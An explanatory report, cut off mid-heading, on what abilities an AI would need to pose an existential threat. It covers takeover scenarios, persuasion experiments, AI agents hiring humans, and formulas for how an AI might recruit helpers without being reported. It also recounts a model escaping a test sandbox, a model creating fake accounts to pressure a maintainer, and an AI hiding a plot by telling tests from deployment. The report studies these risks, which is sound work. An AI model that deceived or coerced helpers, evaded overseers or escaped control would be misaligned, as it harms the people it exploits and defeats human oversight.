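# What a superintelligence would need in order to pose an existential threat

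## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the worry back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more intelligent successor. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In September 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill all humans within a decade, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained for general readers how that might happen.

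An existential threat is something that could cause human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Someone can accept that a superintelligence would be very clever and still doubt that cleverness could cause any of these outcomes. The practical question is therefore what a superintelligence would need to have, or be able to do, to pose such a threat.

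### Two positions

On one view, a superintelligence could threaten humanity as a whole only if it could command human will or control every device. This report calls this the total-control requirement.

People who are worried about AI have described versions of the picture behind this question. A Motherboard article about a talk by the neuroscientist Sam Harris describes a ghost in the hardware rather than marching androids. This ghost is "capable of controlling any device within electronic reach", from weapon systems to the stock market. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of Bostrom's book from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, includes the equally strong premise that the machine is intelligent enough, and has enough physical power, to take control of any resource in the world, even people. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and describe the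 concern in this literature as power-seeking machines seizing critical infrastructure or even all of humanity.

The claim in this form is easy to dismiss, because many devices have no network connection and nobody knows how to command a human will. But sceptics who have worked out their objections in detail ask for less than total control. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), accept that a rogue superintelligence could cause extinction, but only if the economy that keeps AI running were first fully automated, from mining and shipping to chip factories and data centres, or if an AI had autonomous control over weapons of mass destruction. They also consider the reply that an AI could manipulate people into building the power plants or firing the weapons for it, and they recommend better public education about AI and better tools against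 manipulation. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't establish whether the manipulation would work, and if it did, an AI could use people to meet their conditions.

The opposing position starts from an initially ordinary agent, meaning an AI that begins with the access, permissions and resources of normal deployed software and gains any further power by its own actions. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a well-known version in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an excerpt from his book *The Precipice*. Ord's AI first hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers around the world. It then takes over millions more machines, steals money through them, and uses the money, along with blackmail and propaganda, to recruit people. By that stage, Ord says, it would be as powerful as a well-resourced criminal underworld and much harder to eliminate. It would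 then have to escalate again, perhaps by improving its own intelligence, developing new weapons, or manipulating the leaders of major powers. None of these steps involves robots. Ord points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan took control of large parts of the world by using words to get millions of other people to fight.

Ord rightly observes that human criminals have already carried out each of the earlier steps, which is substantial evidence. The last escalation has no such record, so he has to rely on looser precedents: individual humans have sometimes gathered a substantial fraction of all global power, and the human species grew from fewer than a million individuals to control the planet's future. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, adds the case of Francisco Pizarro, who brought down the Inca Empire with a few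 hundred Spaniards by capturing its emperor and breaking up its chain of command. The Inca were in the middle of a civil war, and disease had already weakened them. The conquest shows that a small force can win without anything like total control, but that it may need its victims to be in trouble already.

The two positions differ partly on a point of logic. Command of every human will would be sufficient for domination, since nobody would be left to resist, but this doesn't prove the total-control requirement, which is the claim that such command is *necessary*. Genghis Khan, who commanded a small share of the world's people, is a counterexample, and one is enough to defeat the claim that domination always takes total control. But his example does very little to establish the reply. If something less than total control might be enough, we still need to find out what it is, whether an ordinary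 piece of software could get it, and what everybody else would be doing in the meantime.

The requirement also confuses what an AI would need to begin a takeover with what it would have at the end. An AI that had permanently removed humanity from power would by then have something close to total control, but that would not mean it had needed total control to begin.

### Three outcomes and the argument each one needs

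According to Axios, some people use AI "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. This makes the probabilities that well-known figures give for doom hard to compare. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at between 10% and 25%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at between 10% and 20%, though Hinton also says that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. The wider usage has a basis in philosophy, where Ord, cited in Bales (2025), also counts an unrecoverable collapse and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship as existential catastrophes.

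*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. *Extinction* means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. *Irreversible civilisational collapse* means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. *Permanent disempowerment* means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it, which could happen while people stay healthy and prosperous.

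Each of these outcomes needs its own argument. Extinction is hard to bring about because people live almost everywhere, in very different circumstances, and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. A disaster that killed billions would still fall short, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would happen to the survivors. Collapse has to be permanent to qualify. Societies might stay poor and disorganised for centuries and then recover, so a long dark age doesn't count unless something rules recovery out. Disempowerment doesn't require a disaster. People could hand over one decision after another, each time for a good reason, and anyone who predicts this outcome has to explain why they couldn't take the decisions back.

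Sienicki and Sienicki put part of this into a formula. Let $E$ be the event that at least one of the three outcomes occurs, let $C$ be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that comes about through AI, and let $Q$ be the probability that humanity avoids all three outcomes given that the catastrophe has happened. Then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ and not } C).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% and that humanity would recover from nine such catastrophes out of ten. The first term is then 1%. The second term covers every outcome that arrives without a catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment. Analyzing only dramatic attacks implicitly sets this term to zero. $Q$ is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes together. Multiplying the separate chances of avoiding each one does not give $Q$, because the three are not independent.

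The outcomes also differ in how much control an AI would need over people. To kill everyone, it would have to reach everyone, but it wouldn't have to make anyone obey it. Disempowerment comes closest to requiring total control, because it consists of humans losing control.

### Bostrom's superpowers and his takeover story

Bostrom's book contains the most influential attempt to say which abilities would matter. He lists six "cognitive superpowers", which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes roughly as follows:

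- Intelligence amplification: making itself more intelligent.
- Strategising: reaching distant goals in the face of opposition.
- Social manipulation: winning people's support, steering their actions, and talking its way out of their control.
- Hacking: stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, or breaking out of confinement.
- Technology research: creating military force, surveillance systems or space transport.
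- Economic productivity: earning the money that a takeover would cost.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of global civilisation in that area. To have the hacking superpower, an AI would have to be well ahead of all the world's security experts and their software together, not just better than any single human hacker. This standard becomes harder to meet whenever the rest of the world gets better tools, including better AI. But an AI need not start with all six superpowers, because Bostrom expects that some skills could produce others. An AI that was good at AI research, for example, might use that skill to build social skills it lacked.

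His takeover story has four phases. In the first, which he calls pre-criticality, researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. In the second, recursive self-improvement, the AI does most of that work on its own, its intelligence grows explosively, and it gains any superpowers it lacked. In the third, covert preparation, it makes a robust long-term plan, behaves agreeably, and escapes from human control if it has to. In the fourth, overt implementation, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people so that nobody can oppose it.

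Bostrom's AI therefore doesn't begin with command over humanity either. It gets from a laboratory to domination through the intelligence explosion in the second phase, whereas Ord's AI gets a long way by theft and recruitment before it becomes any more intelligent. Doubt that an AI could improve itself so quickly thus weakens Bostrom's version much more than Ord's.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, disputed the inference from intelligence to power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase earlier in evolution, before humans appeared, had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no power to rule them. A participant in the reading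 group made the related point that human abilities grew immensely over the last 20,000 years because people accumulated knowledge and passed it on, not because of changes in human intelligence.

This is a good objection to any view that intelligence alone leads to power. It is weaker against an AI trained on accumulated human knowledge and connected to human tools, which would start with much of what humans took those 20,000 years to develop. It would still face material obstacles. Pimpale reports the criticism that a decisive new weapon may take energy, physical experiments and time to build, however clever its designer, and may fail when first used in the field.

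### Dangerous without being superintelligent

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala (2018) notes that people worry about a superintelligence because they assume it would have the mental abilities needed to take over the world. He argues that an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, even if it were so bad at poetry or physics that it didn't count as a superintelligence.

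Sotala calls these abilities *crucial capabilities* and concentrates on three that could do enormous damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. He doesn't claim that the list is complete. He also explains why there is no fixed level at which any of them becomes dangerous. The skill with biological weapons needed to threaten the world, for instance, depends on how good the world's defences against disease are. In some positions, no special skill is necessary. For example, someone with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence.

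The idea implies that a superintelligence would only have to lead in the dimensions of intelligence that matter. This answers the common objection that superintelligence is nothing to worry about because no machine will lead in all of them. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, observes in National Geographic that machine intelligence develops so unevenly that there might never be a moment when AI crosses the threshold to general intelligence. People who wait for that moment before worrying could wait too long.

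Sienicki and Sienicki agree that a system could have serious effects without outperforming people in every area. But they add that this does not show that a moderately capable system could bring about an existential outcome. To show that, someone would still have to trace a path all the way to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Sotala's terms help to distinguish the two claims. A *decisive strategic advantage*, a term he takes from Bostrom, means technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Sotala adds the *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and cause ten million or more deaths.

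Sotala has two reasons for setting the standard lower than world domination. First, an AI could wipe out humanity and perish in the process, without ever dominating anything. Second, an AI might act before it was ready to win. Sotala imagines two rival systems, each of which could achieve world domination given enough time to prepare. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so it may do best to strike early, even with a slim chance of success.

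Ten million deaths would be one of the worst events in history, but that is roughly one person in eight hundred, which is far from extinction. A major strategic advantage is therefore easier to reach than a decisive one, and showing that an AI could reach it is weaker evidence of existential risk. Sotala links the two by suggesting that a catastrophe could disrupt institutions so badly that governments would struggle to plan or cooperate, and a later AI might then do much worse damage. This is plausible, but it is an additional step that depends on how well societies would recover between the two events.

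### Ability, motive and the other conditions

The question of what a superintelligence would need concerns its abilities. Whether it would want to harm or displace people is a separate premise. Participants on both sides of the debate can miss this distinction, although the literature generally maintains it. The Karlsruhe map of Bostrom's argument lists the premise about the machine's means separately from the premises about its goals. The Motherboard article grants that a superintelligence with the means to destroy humanity need not have the motivation. In Scientific American, researchers at the RAND Corporation described four things an AI would need to wipe out humankind, and listed an objective of causing extinction separately from control over key physical systems.

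Some well-known objections are entirely about motive. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026), Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues that AIs don't want anything and that a superintelligent one would just wait for instructions. He supports this with an incident from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a supposedly secure test environment, reached the internet, and took information from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had disabled the safeguards that should have prevented this and had told the model to pursue advanced attacks. Kaplan points out that once the model was out, it finished its assigned task and reported the results. He may well be right that it had no aims of its own. But the incident is still a reason to worry about ability, because the model exploited flaws in the systems of two technology companies.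 Kaplan also accepts that a malicious person might set an AI to destroy humanity, in which case the motive would be human and the danger would depend on what the AI could do.

Definitions can also blur the distinction. Bostrom separates having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale prefers to include willingness in the definition, so an actor has the advantage only if it could halt everyone else's development of stronger technology, continue its own, and plausibly bring itself to do so. His example is a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might use it and a democracy would not, so under Pimpale's definition it gives only the terrorist group an advantage. That definition is reasonable for comparing governments, but Bostrom's separation is better suited to a question about ability.

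Intelligence is in any case only part of ability. Sienicki and Sienicki examine five properties of a deployed system that bear on whether it could act with large consequences on its own:

- *Capability*: what it can do at the relevant tasks, which may be quite narrow.
- *Autonomy*: how far it can choose and carry out steps without human approval.
- *Access*: the tools, accounts, communication channels and people through which it can affect anything.
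- *Persistence*: whether its activity continues over time, so that effects can accumulate and plans can change.
- *Strategic competence*: whether it can anticipate opponents, allocate resources and adapt when a plan fails.

They add the weakness of the surrounding safeguards to these and, as a further variable outside the five, the degree to which the system's behaviour departs from what its designers intended. Motive roughly belongs under this last variable. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against using the list as a checklist. A single action through a powerful enough channel could matter without any persistence, and a human user could supply the strategy. They also attach no weights to the factors, so nobody can derive a probability from the scheme. It is mainly useful for showing how much "it would be very intelligent" leaves out. The list also omits the number of AIs. Holden Karnofsky, a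 writer on AI risk, has argued that a large enough population of AIs with only human-level ability could defeat humanity.

As of December 2026, AI agents work alone or in large teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the systems it examined could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios wrote in September that AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

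## What an AI would need from people

Software can send messages and move money, but an initially ordinary agent with no robots would need people for physical tasks such as opening doors, plugging in machines and signing for parcels. In Ord's scenario the AI recruits people, and the RAND researchers' four conditions for extinction include an ability to persuade humans to help. Under the total-control requirement, this dependence becomes an objection, because people could always refuse to help an AI that can't command them.

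Rulers, employers and swindlers have never been able to make whole populations act regardless of what people wanted or believed. They have still gotten people to cooperate by paying them, bargaining with them, persuading them, deceiving them or threatening them. People can refuse in each case, and each method depends on the person holding a particular belief, so it can fail if they lose that belief.

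### Payment

Paying people requires less of them than other ways of getting their help. The AI has to supply money and a clear task. The worker has to believe the money will arrive and see no good reason to refuse the job, but doesn't have to like the employer, share its aims or know what the work is for.

An AI would first need some money. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions anonymously and never "need[ed] to be a human" to do it. Satoshi published a design and a program and dealt with collaborators in writing. Other people ran and improved the software, and demand for the coins gave them their value. Satoshi also gained influence, since strangers worked for years on the project without ever meeting its founder.

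Satoshi's example shows that a person can get very rich without showing their face or verifying their name. It is much weaker evidence that an AI could count on doing the same, because few of the many people who have launched digital currencies have had such success. Satoshi also got rich by offering something that people used openly and for their own reasons. An AI that wanted secret help would still have to use its fortune to get particular people to work for it.

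AI agents began hiring people for ordinary tasks in 2026. In February, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a site where agents can post tasks, pick workers and pay them (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). One agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more (Semafor, *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*). According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), the site counted more than 776,000 sign-ups by July, and its tasks included checking that a shop's address existed and watering a tree that looked dry.

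For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 job posts publicly visible on the site on 20 February. They found that 99 had arrived through software channels instead of the website, though people can use those channels too, so an AI didn't necessarily write them. The median post offered $25 per worker and attracted 29 applications, so many people were willing to work. But requesters had marked only 37 posts as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker in the job. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page as a post asked and sent proof, but never received acceptance or payment. The Ars Technica reporter worked there for two days and earned nothing. If employers on such a site often fail to pay, workers will stop believing that the money will arrive, and offering it will no longer recruit them.

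Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, has let them hire staff. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the lead agent for a café advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. At the company's shop in San Francisco, an agent named Luna hired two full-time workers. In Stockholm, an agent named Mona placed job advertisements, set up the electricity and obtained permits for outdoor seating. Mona was less successful at running the café. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took $5,700 in sales within about a month, while the agent spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, some of it on 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff.

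People will take instructions and wages from an AI, but in San Francisco the agent, Luna, relied on Andon Labs, which legally employs its staff and guarantees their pay (Lichtenberg). Humans also reviewed and carried out Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). According to JURIST, no legal system recognises an agent as a person, so the developer, the account holder or the platform has to be the other party to the contract. RentAHuman also settles its payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers. An AI acting without its owner's knowledge would need a stolen account, an accomplice with an account, or workers who accept cryptocurrency. Mehta and Deshkumar found 13 posts priced in cryptocurrency, so such workers exist, though they may be few.

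Hiring people also gets harder as the task gets worse. Most people want more money for a job that could send them to prison, and many will refuse at any price, though some will do almost anything for enough money. Mehta and Deshkumar did find posts that asked for dishonest work. Eight were for fraudulent accounts or credentials, at a median offer of $13 per worker, and four were for impersonating another person, at a median offer of $60 an hour. So few jobs on the site were completed that we can't tell from these offers how many people would do the work.

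### Bargains

An AI might offer a drug design, or an advantage over a competitor, in return for computing power or protection. It has to supply something the other party can't easily get elsewhere. The other party also has to believe that the AI will keep its word, because in a bargain at least one side usually has to wait for its share. A company that had dealt with an AI for a year and had always received what it was promised would have decent reason to believe this. Payment in advance or through escrow, where a third party holds the money until the job is done, reduces the need for trust.

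A bargain with an AI is risky because the balance of power may change before the AI has to fulfil its side. AISafety.info suggests that a weak AI might simply obey people, that one of roughly human power might trade with them, and that a sufficiently capable one might try to seize control. Anyone who expects that sequence has reason to be wary of trading at the middle stage, because the AI may lose its reason to keep a promise once it no longer needs the other party. The other party also can't sue the AI, since it has no legal identity.

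There is also a limit to what the AI could get by bargaining honestly, because hardly anyone would knowingly help with a plan to kill or disempower everybody, themselves included. It could still trade honestly for resources the plan required, such as computing power, provided that nobody asked what they were for. People might also give it authority without any bargain, just because it did a job well.

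### Persuasion

To persuade someone, an AI has to give reasons that the person comes to think are good. In the best-known early tests of whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement, a human played the AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took that role in two text conversations in March and July 2002, each lasting at least two hours, with a volunteer "gatekeeper". He agreed to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if he wasn't released, and both gatekeepers let him out. The usual rules, as set out in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, forbid real bribes and threats and require the gatekeeper to release the AI knowingly. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* quotes Yudkowsky on three later games for higher stakes, of which he won one and lost two. These games count against the claim that nobody could ever be talked into releasing an AI.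 They are poor evidence for anything more, because there were only five of them, the players kept the conversations secret, and a gatekeeper who gives in during a game doesn't release anything dangerous.

There is now much better evidence about persuasion by real AI systems. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader. They weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

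The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems beat the debaters by a further 4.6 points. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm lost to the AI systems by 5.9 points. Forty-three of the debaters then received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

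The AI's advantage came largely from writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. This suggests that the lead didn't come from special insight into the human mind. A superintelligence might discover better methods, but there was no sign of them in these experiments.

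In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence. But the effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after four and a half months there was no detectable effect on a new donation.

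The AI was very persuasive, but it was far from being able to command people. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking with the various groups of humans. Just over half of the opponents who talked with the AI still didn't support the proposal.

The participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to raise a political subject itself. They built a chatbot with the features of the popular ones and got registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups for another eight weeks. One group kept the normal chatbot. The second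 got a version with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third used the normal chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the margin of error included zero. The single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a broader scale combining three questions, the covert effect was just detectable at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

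The covert chatbot had little effect partly because it rarely made its argument about basic income. The subject came up in only 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities for it. But those who did see it didn't change their views much either. The covert chatbot's passages about basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Participants in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

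The two studies are consistent in showing that a chatbot can change many people's opinions if they sit down to discuss an issue, but struggles to do so in passing. The result from Velez and colleagues suggests that an AI would find it hard to shift a whole electorate unnoticed, though they tested a deliberately restrained instruction and a system without special training in persuasion. An AI looking for a few helpers could spend hours with each of them, so the open conversation is the closer comparison. An important difference is that a chatbot arguing for basic income can be frank about what it wants, while an AI recruiting helpers might have to hide its aims.

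Changing people's opinions also doesn't necessarily get them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier experiments in which AI systems asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two studies, a conversation with the AI raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most didn't produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue, the best approach for changing minds, was the least effective of eight approaches for getting people to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause, so a recruiter might do better to look for people who already half agree than to try to convert opponents.

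No one in these experiments was asked to do anything harmful. The largest sacrifice measured was a small amount of money, some effort or a signature, for a good or at least respectable cause. Someone an AI asked to copy a password or disable an alarm would risk punishment, might have moral objections, and could sleep on it or ask a friend. A long plot would also need people to stay persuaded, and the effects of a single conversation mostly wore off within months. Repeated conversations might sustain the effects, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that to future research. The evidence therefore supports the view that AI can be better than skilled humans at ordinary persuasion by text, but how far that skill would carry over to persuading people to commit serious crimes is unknown.

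### Deception and threats

Deception avoids the moral objection by hiding what the act is for. The AI has to give the person a believable story about the task that survives any checks they make. The story can be very simple. In an example from JURIST, somebody wants to know a stranger's daily movements. An agent could pay one worker to confirm when the stranger leaves a certain building each morning, another to photograph an address in the afternoon, and a third to note which car is parked at a third address at night. Each would report one dull fact, and only the agent and whoever instructed it would have all the information.

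Workers on RentAHuman already see the task without its purpose. They also can't reliably tell who posted it. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of the 303 posts were labeled "human", including all 99 that had come through software channels. An AI may also invent people. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a software project. And people are not good at catching false statements in conversation. In the debating experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

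Some defences take little effort. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for screening job posts, which flagged 52 of the 303 with one false alarm. But such rules catch posts that look suspicious, and the errands in JURIST's example don't. The task itself puts a firmer limit on deception. Watching a building seems harmless to someone who doesn't know the reason, so it is easy to disguise. Switching off a safety system is harder to disguise, because the engineer told to do it will want to know why, whatever the cover story, and so will colleagues who notice that it is off. How much an AI could achieve with unwitting helpers therefore depends on whether its plan can be divided into tasks that all look innocent, including the last one.

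An AI that uses threats doesn't have to explain what the task is for. It does need a harm that it could plausibly inflict, such as publishing a secret or emptying a bank account. The person has to believe that the harm will follow if they refuse and won't follow if they comply. The second belief is harder to create, because the victim knows that a blackmailer who still has the secret can come back with another demand. People who are threatened also know that somebody hostile is at work, and they have a strong motive to find help. Threats clearly work on some people, since criminals do extort money successfully. Over many victims, though, threats are probably the method most likely to send someone to the police.

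### The chance that nobody reports it

All five methods carry the risk that someone will talk. Suppose an AI approaches $n$ people with a request that would give it away, and each of them independently reports it with probability $p$. One person stays silent with probability $1-p$, so the chance that all of them do is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If the AI approaches 100 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 37%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is about 90%. The 1% and 0.1% figures are only illustrations, and the real one would vary enormously with the request.

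An AI that needed only a few helpers could have a good chance of staying hidden. If each person it approached had a 1% chance of reporting it, it could approach ten people and stay hidden about nine times out of ten. We therefore can't rely on most people refusing to help, because a plot may not need most people. But the chance of secrecy falls quickly as the number of people approached grows, to one half at 69 people and less than one in 20,000 at 1,000. An AI couldn't secretly recruit an army this way unless nearly every recruit didn't know there was anything to report.

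The $n$ in the formula counts everyone the AI approaches, including those who say no. If only one person in a hundred would agree to a request, the AI should expect to make about a hundred approaches for each helper. In general, if a fraction $q$ of people would agree, finding $k$ helpers takes about $k/q$ approaches, and the chance that nobody reports any of them is roughly

$$e^{-kp/q}.$$

The AI's prospects thus depend on how many people would report its request for each person willing to help. The worse the request, the fewer people agree to it and the more report it. Advertising publicly doesn't solve the problem. The median job post that Mehta and Deshkumar collected had 695 views. If each view came from a different person and one viewer in a thousand would report a suspicious post, the chance of at least one report would be about 50%.

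The simple formula assumes that people decide independently, but they often wouldn't, because the same cover story may work or fail with all of them. Suppose the story has an even chance of convincing everyone, so that nobody makes a report, and otherwise each person has a 2% chance of making one. The average chance is still 1%, but the chance that 100 people all stay silent rises from 37% to about 57%. Helpers who know one another can also compare notes, which makes $p$ larger for all of them.

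A report would lead to discovery only if somebody read it, believed it and knew what to do about it, and a complaint about an odd online job might sit unread for weeks. But banks and system administrators may notice something even if every helper keeps quiet. An AI could improve its odds most by approaching only people who were likely to agree and unlikely to talk, which would require knowing a good deal about them beforehand.

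## Knowing the targets, the overseers and itself

Suppose an AI needs ten helpers for a secret plan, one person in a hundred would agree to its request, and one in a thousand would report it. By the formula $e^{-kp/q}$, the chance that nobody reports it is about 37%. If the AI could find a group in which one person in ten would agree and one in a thousand would still report it, the chance would be about 90%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much an AI could gain by knowing more about people, without becoming more persuasive.

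Knowing its targets, its overseers and itself is part of an AI's strategic awareness, which is the ability to model people, institutions and itself accurately enough to plan how gaining or keeping power would serve its goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made strategic awareness one of three conditions an AI would have to meet for the kind of takeover he worried about. He put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%.

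### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith says an AI has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, give significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. Like Sotala's crucial capabilities, this is a lower standard than superintelligence. The AI may consist of many smaller systems working together.

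An AI engages in *agentic planning* if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. People do this when they plan a trip and then take it. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves. He doesn't count a thermostat. He also doesn't count a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, because writing a plan is different from choosing one's own actions to reach a goal.

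*Strategic awareness* depends on how much of the world those models cover. They have to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow if the AI gained or kept power over people and its surroundings. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the AI could say, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The AI also has to use this knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models nothing beyond the board. A chatbot might answer both of Carlsmith's questions well and still lack it, if the answers had no influence on what it did.

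Carlsmith thinks the danger requires all three because he is worried about an opponent rather than an accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. He gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because its objectives are flawed, sends power to only one of them during certain storms. The other town may suffer badly, but people can find and fix the fault if the AI doesn't try to get more computers or resist the engineers who come to correct it.

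An AI without agentic planning wouldn't pursue goals in a way that brought it into conflict with the engineers. An AI that planned but lacked strategic awareness wouldn't recognize that power over the engineers could help it, and the argument about instrumental goals starts with that recognition. An AI with both but without advanced capability would probably fail if it tried to gain that power.

These conditions are closer to necessary than sufficient. Carlsmith says he set the standard for capability low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening. The conditions are also meant for the route to catastrophe he examines, in which AI systems seek power for their own objectives. On other routes, a human user could supply the strategic awareness that the AI lacked.

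Carlsmith expects developers to build such systems mainly because planning and awareness are useful. An AI that helps run a company has to understand customers, competitors and regulators. Training on huge amounts of internet text also makes it hard to keep an AI ignorant of its own position. But Carlsmith is cautious about this argument, because people have often wrongly assumed that a machine would need some human ability to do a task. A company might also divide a chief executive's planning among several systems, with one proposing plans, another predicting earnings and a third checking whether the plans were legal. None of these systems would have to be a strategically aware planner, although Carlsmith points out that the combination still could be one.

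In 2021, Carlsmith thought existing AI systems lacked planning, awareness or both. The agents of 2026 carry out long, multi-step tasks, so it is hard to deny that they plan. It is less clear how much they understand about their own situation.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Strategic awareness requires an AI to understand the people its plan would affect, those who could intervene, and its own situation. It could understand some of these well and others badly, just as a swindler can understand his victims well and still go to prison because one of them was an undercover police officer.

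The AI's model of the people affected would help it decide whom to approach and what to say. The model would have to cover their jobs and institutions as well as their personalities. Someone may be willing to approve a payment but have no authority to do so, and an AI that didn't know this would risk being reported for a request that couldn't succeed.

To judge whether others could stop its plan, the AI would have to know who might notice, how quickly they would react and what they could shut off. This is probably harder than understanding a single target, because overseers have reasons to keep their methods private and to change them after each incident. An AI that excelled at persuasion might talk an employee into handing over a password without knowing that the employer's security team reviewed every login.

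An AI with a model of its own situation would know, for example, which accounts it could use, how soon a newer version might replace it, and whether the task in front of it was real. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds to Carlsmith's argument the condition that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. An AI that was plotting something would reveal its plot to the people examining it if it mistook a test for the real world. If it made the opposite mistake, it might miss its best opportunity, or do something reckless because it thought nothing was at stake.

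### Acting now or waiting

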